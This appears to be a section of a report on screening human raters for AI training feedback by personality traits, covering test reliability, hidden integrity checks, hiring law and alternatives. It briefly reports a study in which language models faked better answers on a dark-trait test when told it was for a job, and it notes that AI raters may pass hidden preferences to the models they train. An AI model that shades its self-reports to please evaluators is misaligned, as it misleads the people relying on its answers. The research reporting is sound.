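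Schimmack (2021) argues that these tests are noisy and add nothing to what cheaper questionnaires already reveal. He estimates that only about 20% of the variation in scores on the race test reflects racial preferences, compared with 64% for a test of political orientation. In a study of more than 3,000 medical students over six years, race-test scores from different years correlated at only 0.37 to 0.40. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) likewise describe implicit measures as often unstable over time, even when they are adequately consistent within one session. *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021) rejects Schimmack's conclusions and defends the test as a measure of automatic thought. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) points out that two nearly identical versions of the test may agree only because they share a procedure.

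Schimmack's criticism is less damaging in hiring than in research. If 20% of the variation is valid, scores correlate at about 0.45 with the trait, the same as the unfakeable test in the example above. A test that measures the same thing as an honest questionnaire, only less accurately, could still be useful when applicants won't answer honestly. But a new test for sadism could be as weak as the one for self-esteem, whose scores correlated at only 0.13 with people's own ratings. Clare Harris also considers implicit tests too easy to manipulate, unless researchers combine them with measurements of pupil size.

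Laboratory tasks have a different weakness. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and nearly everyone is slower when the word "red" is in blue ink. This is one of the most dependable findings in psychology, but the task is poor at ranking individuals. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why. An experiment works best when everyone responds alike, while a test of individuals needs them to differ:

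reliability = B / (B + S + E)

B is the variance between people's true scores, S is the variance from changes that affect everyone between sessions, and E is the variance from random error. Suppose mismatched words slow people by 80 milliseconds on average, the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 15, and random error has a standard deviation of 20. Almost everyone will show the effect. But with no change between sessions, reliability is 225 / (225 + 400), or 0.36. If the true effect varied with a standard deviation of 40, reliability would be 0.80.

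Hedge and colleagues gave students seven such tasks twice, three weeks apart, with 720 trials in the Stroop task alone. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* lists many later studies confirming that tasks of this kind tend to have low reliability when people repeat them. Better design can help, as *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports modified tasks that measured individuals reliably in under 100 trials. However, *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, based on more than 250 people, found that a stable score may require testing on more than one day.

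These tasks measure attention and self-control, so they might help find careless raters but not spiteful ones. A game in which people can pay to hurt a stranger comes closer to measuring spite. But applicants can easily see the right thing to do in such a game, so Clare Harris doesn't think games are promising for screening.

### Asking other people, or measuring the body

A former colleague may know that an applicant bullies people. Clare Harris was at first sceptical of references and anonymous reviews by colleagues, because a charming person can win over the reviewers and a powerful one can frighten them. Another commenter objected that people with malevolent traits often struggle to hide them and have to keep changing their social circles. Harris largely accepted this for people without much power. Most applicants for rating work have little power, so few referees will fear them. The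 bigger difficulty is that many freelancers have no colleagues who know them well, and applicants normally choose their own referees.

Clare Harris is more interested in the body's involuntary responses. Researchers have compared people with and without callous traits by measuring how their pupils react to upsetting pictures, how strongly they startle, and how their brains respond to emotional faces. The equipment for recording pupils or electrical activity at the scalp is fairly cheap and portable, but brain scanners are expensive and hard to move. She warns that many of the effects are small and that no single method would be useful for screening.

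She therefore suggests combining methods whose errors are unrelated. If four measures each correlate at 0.3 with a trait and their errors are independent, their average correlates at 0.53 with it. But if shared errors raise the correlation between any two measures to 0.5, the average reaches only 0.38. She doesn't know whether measures with unrelated errors exist. Even if they do, a developer could hardly send equipment to thousands of raters who work from home, and many people would refuse to let an employer record their brain activity.

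### Hidden checks in real work

Some police forces secretly test their officers' integrity by giving them a chance to misbehave that looks like ordinary work. Rating work suits this approach because developers can mix prepared comparisons with real ones. A check for spite might contain a request for help with a rude neighbour and two equally competent answers, one of which adds a way to humiliate the neighbour.

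Since a spiteful rater can pass ordinary check items, some hidden checks must offer a chance to be cruel. If ordinary raters choose the cruel answer 20% of the time and spiteful ones 90%, flagging anyone who chooses it on at least six of ten checks would catch nearly all the spiteful raters and fewer than 1% of the others. If spiteful raters choose it only 35% of the time, the developer needs about 50 checks to catch 81% of them, and would also flag 6% of ordinary raters.

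Hidden checks have an advantage over questionnaires because raters who can't distinguish the checks from real comparisons can only fake by choosing the decent answer every time, which is what the developer wants. The advantage disappears if raters recognise the checks, perhaps because they have shared them online or because a prepared request reads like a test. A patient rater could also behave well until the developer moves him to work with fewer checks. And the method requires people to do some work before they are selected, so a developer would have to use it in a paid trial whose ratings don't go into training.

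The methods compare roughly as follows. The reliabilities for the two kinds of questionnaire come from the honest condition in Wetzel and colleagues' study, and the last three columns are rough judgments.

| Method | Reliability | Resistance to faking | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.79–0.91 | Low | Very low | Low, but higher for questions about dark traits |
| Forced choice | 0.68–0.84 | Moderate for ordinary traits, low for dark ones | Low once written | Much like self-report |
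| Implicit tests | About 0.4 over several years for race | Disputed | Low | Moderate |
| Laboratory tasks | Often low | Good for speed tasks, poor for moral games | Moderate, because they need many trials | Low |
| Reports by others | Depends on who knows the applicant | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Physiological measures | Uncertain, with small effects | Probably good | High for remote workers | High |
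| Hidden checks | About 0.85 for 50 checks with an average correlation of 0.10 | Good while raters can't recognise them | Low | Low if raters know that checks exist |

Hidden checks look like the best choice for ordinary raters because they are cheap and measure the conduct that matters. References and interviews are worth adding for specialists, who may be the only people judging a dangerous topic.

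### Applicants and employers with AI

An applicant can now use a language model to work out which answers look good. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a test of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism built from everyday scenarios. In one condition, they told the models that the answers were private. In another, they said the test was part of selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre, but didn't tell the models to make a good impression. Most of the models gave answers that lowered their scores when told about the job. Scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism changed the most, and scores for psychopathy changed less consistently.

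Popa and colleagues tested models without human users. Still, an applicant who pastes the questions into a chatbot and mentions the job could probably get flattering answers without asking for them. Matching a particular employer's ideal may be harder. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), language models took a standard questionnaire of the kind technology companies use to hire software engineers, and their answers differed sharply from what companies prefer. Models have since improved, and an applicant can also paste in the job description.

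Wetzel and colleagues had experts fill in the questionnaire as the ideal candidate would, which suggests how much further a skilled helper could raise scores. On conscientiousness, the experts' answers were 3.06 standard deviations above the average honest score with ratings, compared with 1.62 for ordinary people who were faking. With matched forced choice, the figures were 0.74 and 0.47. If a chatbot fakes as well as these experts, forced choice will still limit how high scores can go. But applicants who use the same chatbot would get nearly the same scores, and we would learn very little about them from the test.

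Supervised testing would make this kind of help harder to use, but it would cost more. A rater could also pass hidden checks by asking a chatbot which answer is better. A spiteful rater who does this for every comparison is harmless, but the developer pays human wages for AI feedback.

Employers can also use AI to infer applicants' traits from their writing. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested this with several models, including GPT-4 and some much smaller ones. One of the small models judged agreeableness from about 2,500 essays and scored between 0.50 and 0.62 on scales where 1 is perfect, which is close to chance. Newer models may do better with longer samples, but applicants can have a chatbot write those too. Text written before someone applied is harder to fake, though collecting it raises McAuliffe's worry about privacy.

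### Would people accept being tested?

*Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2022) asked a representative sample of 446 people in the UK whether it would be acceptable for AI to measure 17 traits. For moral traits, such as bravery and sexism, 40% said it was unacceptable and 26% acceptable. Opposition was stronger for traits related to mental health, at 49% to 23%, and weaker for other personality traits, at 34% to 30%. A test for psychopathy might face both kinds of objection, since it judges a person's morals and resembles a diagnosis.

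People were less willing to let AI score bad traits than good ones. Purcell and Bonnefon suspect that this difference may be only a matter of wording. People might object less to a test for "antiracism" than to one for "racism". A developer could call its test a measure of kindness, but applicants might feel deceived if they learned it was meant to find sadists.

Acceptance was higher for traits that people thought AI could measure well, but more accurate tests may not be enough to persuade people. In a further experiment, the researchers sorted 495 Americans into 16 moral profiles based on their answers to questions about their moral views, and 88% of the participants underestimated how common their own profile was. Many people think that AI is worse at judging unusual profiles, and the more strongly they believe this, the less they trust it to judge their own.

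The survey asked the general public about AI, and people may feel differently about a questionnaire, a hidden check or a test they must pass to get a job. Developers can reduce the risk of a backlash by telling applicants that the work includes checks, what the checks are for and how to appeal a result. They only need to keep secret which comparisons are the checks.

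## What should give way when the criteria conflict?

Few traits do well on all three criteria. Almost everyone wants raters who don't enjoy cruelty, and a cruel rater could plausibly make a model more dangerous, but applicants hide cruelty. Carelessness is far easier to detect but less strongly linked to catastrophe. A developer with a limited budget has to decide which weakness to accept.

### Why the criteria pull apart

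The traits most relevant to risk tend to be hard to measure because the conduct they cause is rare and shameful. Suppose a rater judges 2,000 comparisons in a month, and only one in 500 gives a spiteful person an opportunity to act on that spite. The developer then has four chances to notice spite, but nearly 2,000 to notice that a rater doesn't read responses to the end.

Testing for carefulness instead wouldn't solve this, since a spiteful rater can be very careful. A developer would do better to keep testing for spitefulness, but only to exclude the most spiteful raters. Hidden checks in a paid trial can catch the few people who keep choosing the cruel answer, even if the checks can't rank every applicant by spitefulness.

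A precise measure can also miss most of a trait. Software can record whether raters opened the sources they said they checked, and 50 such records might give a reliability of 0.90. But honesty about checking sources is only one part of honesty. If it correlates 0.5 with honesty as a whole, the records' correlation with overall honesty is about 0.5 × √0.90, or 0.47. A mixture of references and varied tasks might have a reliability of only 0.60 and still correlate with overall honesty at up to √0.60, or 0.77.

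The narrow test is still the better choice if falsehoods get into the training data because raters don't open the sources. The developer should then call it a source-checking test, so that nobody assumes the people who pass are honest about everything else.

Agreement usually shrinks as the definition of a trait gets more exact. Nearly everyone wants kind raters, but whoever writes a test of kindness has to decide which answers are right, such as whether a kind rater should prefer the response that tells a teenager his novel isn't ready for publishers. If 95% of people accept each of 20 such verdicts, and their views on different verdicts are unrelated, only 36% accept the whole answer key. In practice, people who accept one verdict are more likely to accept others, so the true figure would be higher, but still well below 95%.

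The developer can ask people from different political parties and religions to take the test, and keep only the questions on which large majorities of every group choose the same answer. Most of the remaining questions will be about extreme behavior, such as mocking a bereaved user. These questions can identify cruel applicants but can't distinguish kind applicants from very kind ones, which is another reason to exclude the lowest scorers instead of hiring the highest.

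Agreement shouldn't give way to accuracy. A developer that wants its model to refuse more requests about chemistry could hire unusually cautious raters or write the rule into their instructions. Both would change the model, but outsiders can read and criticise a written rule, while selecting raters by a personality cut-off hides the same decision in the hiring process.

A trait doesn't have to be popular to prevent a disaster. This would be a serious argument for selecting raters on a contested trait if selection were the only way to make a model cautious. But written rules can also make a model cautious, and nobody has shown that selecting raters on a contested trait prevents anything that a written rule wouldn't.

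### Illustration 1: a better test or a stricter cut-off?

The earlier formula for the benefit of selection also works in standard deviations (SD):

expected change in ratings = selection intensity × test–trait correlation × trait–rating correlation

Selection intensity is how far the hired applicants' average test score exceeds the average for all applicants. The formula assumes that test scores are related to ratings only through the trait. It would be inaccurate if, for example, the test also measured vocabulary and people with large vocabularies rated differently.

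Suppose the two correlations are 0.6 and 0.3, which would be optimistic for a dark trait in job applicants. Keeping the top half gives a selection intensity of 0.80 and a gain of 0.80 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.14 SD. Keeping the top fifth raises the intensity to 1.40 and the gain to 0.25 SD. If raters catch 80% of misleading answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, keeping the top half raises the average to 81.4% and keeping the top fifth raises it to 82.5%.

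Even a test that correlated perfectly with the trait would give a gain of only 0.24 SD if the developer kept the top half of applicants. The developer could get the same gain from a mediocre test by hiring one in five applicants instead of one in two. That is easy with a long list of generalists but may be impossible with experts in hostage negotiation. Hiring only the top scorers also favors applicants who fake their answers.

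To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 SD, a developer would have to compare about 800 selected raters with 800 unselected ones. A company with 40 raters, like OpenAI in 2022, could select by trait for years without learning whether this helped.

The formula measures how much selection changes ratings, not how much harm those changes prevent. Suppose spite correlates 0.5 with ratings and a test correlates 0.2 with spite. Keeping the better-scoring half of raters then shifts ratings by 0.08 SD. If carefulness correlates 0.15 with ratings and its test correlates 0.6 with carefulness, the shift is 0.07 SD. Although the shifts are almost equal, a developer should prefer to select on spite if that changes ratings about how to treat an enemy and selecting on carefulness only corrects dates.

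### Illustration 2: how many harmless people to turn away?

Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants have an extreme trait, such as a strong enjoyment of cruelty. A test correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other applicants. Rejecting everyone it flags excludes 114 people, 16 with the trait and 98 without it. Four of the remaining 886 have the trait, so its share falls from 2% to 0.45%.

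About six in seven of the rejected applicants are harmless. If the test wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless people, as in an earlier example, it would reject 49 of them instead of 98, but the share of harmful people among those hired would barely change, from 0.45% to 0.43%. Nearly all the harm from false alarms therefore falls on applicants, and a developer with plenty of applicants has little reason of its own to reduce false alarms.

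One remedy is to give everyone who fails a second test and reject only those who fail both. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first's, the developer rejects about 13 people with the trait and 10 without it, and 0.74% of those hired have the trait. Compared with using a single test, this rejects 88 fewer people without the trait but hires about three more with it. The single test is better only if hiring one rater with the trait is worse than turning away about 28 applicants without it.

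It probably isn't for ordinary comparisons, where other raters outvote a spiteful one, but it could easily be for a rater who will be the only judge of a dangerous topic.

### Illustration 3: two groups with different averages

Suppose two groups of applicants have average scores 0.3 SD apart, perhaps because of a real difference or a badly translated question. If the developer sets its cut-off to keep the top half of the higher-scoring group, it passes 38% of the other, and the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.76. If it removes only the bottom tenth of the higher-scoring group, it passes 84% of the other, and the ratio is 0.93. Keeping only the top fifth, which gave the largest gain in the first illustration, lowers the ratio to 0.63.

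Ratios of pass rates make differences in exclusion look small. The same cut-off rejects 10% of one group and 16% of the other, so people in the second group are 1.6 times as likely to fail, but the ratio of pass rates is 0.93. The effects of several such tests can also add up. If raters must pass three of them, each measuring something different, the ratio falls to 0.80, and with four it falls to 0.75.

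US regulators have used these ratios for decades. Under the four-fifths guideline, set out by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), they generally treat a pass rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In this illustration, keeping the top half would fall short of the guideline, while removing the bottom tenth would meet it. The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. Regulators normally look at the whole hiring process first, and examine separate tests only if they find a gap overall.

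### Hiring law in the United States

The guideline is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 to help apply Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Title VII forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and covers tests that treat everyone alike but exclude one group more than another. In a lawsuit over such a test, the applicant first has to show that the test causes the gap between groups. The employer must then show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally effective test that produces a smaller gap.

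Two other provisions of the guidelines are directly relevant to choosing traits. When two tests are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. Evidence that is good enough to support a pass-or-fail test may not justify ranking applicants by score if ranking has a greater adverse impact. Both provisions favour using tests to screen out low scorers rather than to hire the top scorers.

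The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) extended this approach to selection tools that use AI and discussed how to assess their adverse impact. A 2025 executive order then led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact, the legal term for such unequal effects, in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which called the guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that they impose liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. Under the opinion, selection tests are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a test rationally serves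 a valid business purpose.

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the Uniform Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths guideline, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports that the agency has approved the final rule.

Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), written when the agency was only planning to withdraw the guidelines, explains that withdrawal leaves Title VII in force. Bloomberg Government likewise warned that the Justice Department's opinion didn't free employers to stop monitoring their tests. Some states and cities are also tightening their rules, for example by requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers do, however,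 lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is job-related.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the central question about any screening device is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She was writing mainly about AI tools, but a test for spite would also be hard to defend by that standard, since nobody has shown that scores on one predict how people rate AI outputs. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a plausible argument might be enough. But courts don't have to accept that reading, so a developer has good reason to collect evidence that its test predicts ratings. It needs that evidence anyway to find out whether selection works.

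Many raters may fall outside these rules because Title VII protects employees and job applicants, and most raters are contractors. But courts look at how much control a company has over the work, whatever the contract calls the worker. Title VII also covers religion, but the four-fifths guideline doesn't, so a developer that checked only race and sex could miss that the older open-mindedness scales gave religious people lower scores.

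The Americans with Disabilities Act makes clinical tests risky because it bars employers from giving medical examinations before making a job offer. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), which was about promotions, a federal appeals court held that a questionnaire designed partly to diagnose mental illness counted as a medical examination. A test that claims to diagnose psychopathy could also count as one. A work trial that records how often applicants choose cruel answers is less likely to, because it measures how they do the job rather than diagnosing a condition.

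### Hiring law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI used in hiring more than personality tests. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they select or evaluate job candidates, or if they assign tasks to workers according to their personal traits, so it could cover software that sends sensitive comparisons only to raters with certain scores. Companies that build high-risk systems must manage the risks, document the systems and allow for human oversight. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems.

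Under the Act, a model that infers agreeableness from an essay is an AI system, but a questionnaire with a fixed scoring key probably isn't. The Act also bans most AI that infers people's emotions at work from their faces or other biometric data. That would probably rule out software that infers callousness from how applicants' pupils react to upsetting pictures.

The General Data Protection Regulation applies whether or not a developer uses AI. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, which could include rejecting applicants by score. Where it allows such a decision because it is needed for a contract or the applicant consented, the applicant can ask for a human to review it. A score for psychopathy might also count as health data, which the regulation protects more strictly.

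### Eight traits compared

The scores below are rough judgments about people applying for rating work. The relevance scores are based mostly on argument, since hardly anyone has tested whether these traits change ratings.

| Trait | Relevance to risk | Agreement | Measurability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about the work | High: a rater who invents checks lets falsehoods through | High: no major group wants dishonest raters | Medium: records of work reveal some lies, but questionnaires are easy to fake |
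| Low sadism and spite | High: cruel choices could teach cruelty, and spite could worsen conflicts between AIs | High: people of any politics can oppose cruelty | Low by questionnaire, perhaps medium with hidden checks |
| Restraint in revenge | Medium: vengefulness is common, but it affects few requests | Medium: people condemn excess but disagree about punishment | Medium: pairs of proportionate and excessive answers could work, but need testing |
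| Carefulness | Medium: careless raters reward convincing mistakes | High: hardly anyone wants careless raters | High: check items and repeats observe it directly |
| Resistance to false arguments | High: training can teach models to exploit gullible raters | High: hardly anyone wants raters who are easily fooled | Medium: it needs about 100 questions, and stronger arguments as models improve |
| Open-minded thinking | Medium: it predicts good reasoning, but not freedom from myside bias | Medium: more isn't always better, and scores lean liberal | Medium: good scales exist, but applicants describe themselves |
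| Empathy | Low to medium: its link with ratings disappeared in a follow-up study | Medium: most people value it, but a sizeable minority distrust it | Low: applicants can easily claim it |
| Wisdom | High: wise raters should notice distant consequences | High for the word, lower for any exact definition | Low: nobody has an accepted test |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake. Wisdom and carefulness have similar totals, but no test of wisdom exists, while a developer can already select raters for carefulness.

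Hiring the highest scorers makes the most sense when the trait is resistance to false arguments, at least for factual work. Applicants can't score well by claiming to have it, more of it is better, and the test resembles the job. Carefulness also meets the criteria well, but check items and repeated items already test for it.

### When another remedy does better

Some ways of improving ratings are cheaper than selecting raters by trait. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds and propose a remedy for each. If raters have no real preference, developers should exclude their ratings or give them less weight. If raters make up a preference on the spot, developers should improve how they ask and interpret the answers cautiously. If the question distorts the answers, developers should rewrite it or screen the raters. If preferences are genuine, developers should use those preferences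 and represent the disagreement. Screening raters is one option for only one of the four kinds, so developers should find out why their ratings are bad before they start testing applicants.

Clearer instructions work better than selecting raters by trait when willing raters don't know what the developer wants. If half the raters mark down long answers and half reward them, one sentence about length could remove more disagreement than screening raters with any personality test. Instructions can also curb ordinary vengefulness, but they won't stop someone who wants the model to be cruel.

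**Training** works better than selection when raters lack a skill they could learn, such as tracing a quotation to its source. A short course that raised everyone's performance by 0.14 SD would match the gain from keeping the top half in the first illustration, without rejecting anyone. The EEOC's guidelines advised employers not to select for skills that people normally learn in a brief orientation if such selection has an adverse impact. Training does little to stop malicious raters, because it also teaches them which answers look acceptable. It can also undermine a panel meant to represent the public, whose members are supposed to use their own judgment.

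When the developer already has a record of raters' work, weighting raters does better than rejecting them, and nobody has to lose their job because of a test score. If raters' mistakes are independent, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater can outvote five 60% raters.

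Setting these weights requires knowing each rater's accuracy. Consistency isn't a safe substitute, since a spiteful rater can be perfectly consistent, though weighting by consistency works better against people who click at random. Alsagheer and colleagues recommend weighting by reliability and recording raters' histories on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Any shared history would let a new employer use evidence from an old one, but one company's mistake could then follow a rater everywhere.

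A system can also learn whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Rachel Freedman's method, which treats raters like slot machines with different odds and chooses whom to consult so as to learn what people want as quickly as possible. In experiments it did much better than picking raters at random. Freedman also applied it to finding the best vaccine quickly using COVID tests of varying accuracy. The method suits work where raters' knowledge varies widely and the developer asks many similar questions. It is less suited to guarding against rare malice, because the system may have too few relevant comparisons to learn from.

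**More raters per comparison** do better when mistakes are independent and most people are right. When most people make the same mistake, a majority vote makes things worse:

| Situation | One rater is right | A majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 70% | 84% |
| Misleading answer that fools most people | 20% | 6% |
| The same answer, with raters selected by trait | 22.5% | 8% |
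| The same answer, with the evidence on screen | 60% | 68% |

These figures are also illustrative. The third row uses the gain of 2.5 percentage points from keeping the top fifth of raters, and the fourth assumes that raters see evidence that helps a lot, such as the log of a failed booking. If a false answer fools most people, choosing slightly better raters hardly helps. Extra raters are most useful for safety tests and written criteria, where nothing else offsets one person's mistake. For training a reward model, the same money may be better spent on new comparisons, since the model already averages over similar ones.

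AI feedback does better when people can write down a standard that a model can apply reliably. A developer can then correct a mistake by changing the instructions once. But asking the same model five times is a little like asking one person five times, because it repeats its mistakes. It may also share blind spots with the model it is training, and pass on hidden preferences if the two are built alike, as in Kim and Choi's experiments. Human raters are a useful check partly because they make different mistakes.

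AI feedback also changes who is worth testing. Suppose a thorough assessment costs $500 per person. Testing the 30,000 people who reportedly work for Mercor in a given week would cost $15 million, and most of them have little influence on any model. Testing 20 people who write the principles for an AI rater, or check its judgments on dangerous topics, would cost $10,000. Trait selection helps most in these small groups, because one dishonest or spiteful person could affect millions of judgments and there may be nobody to outvote them.
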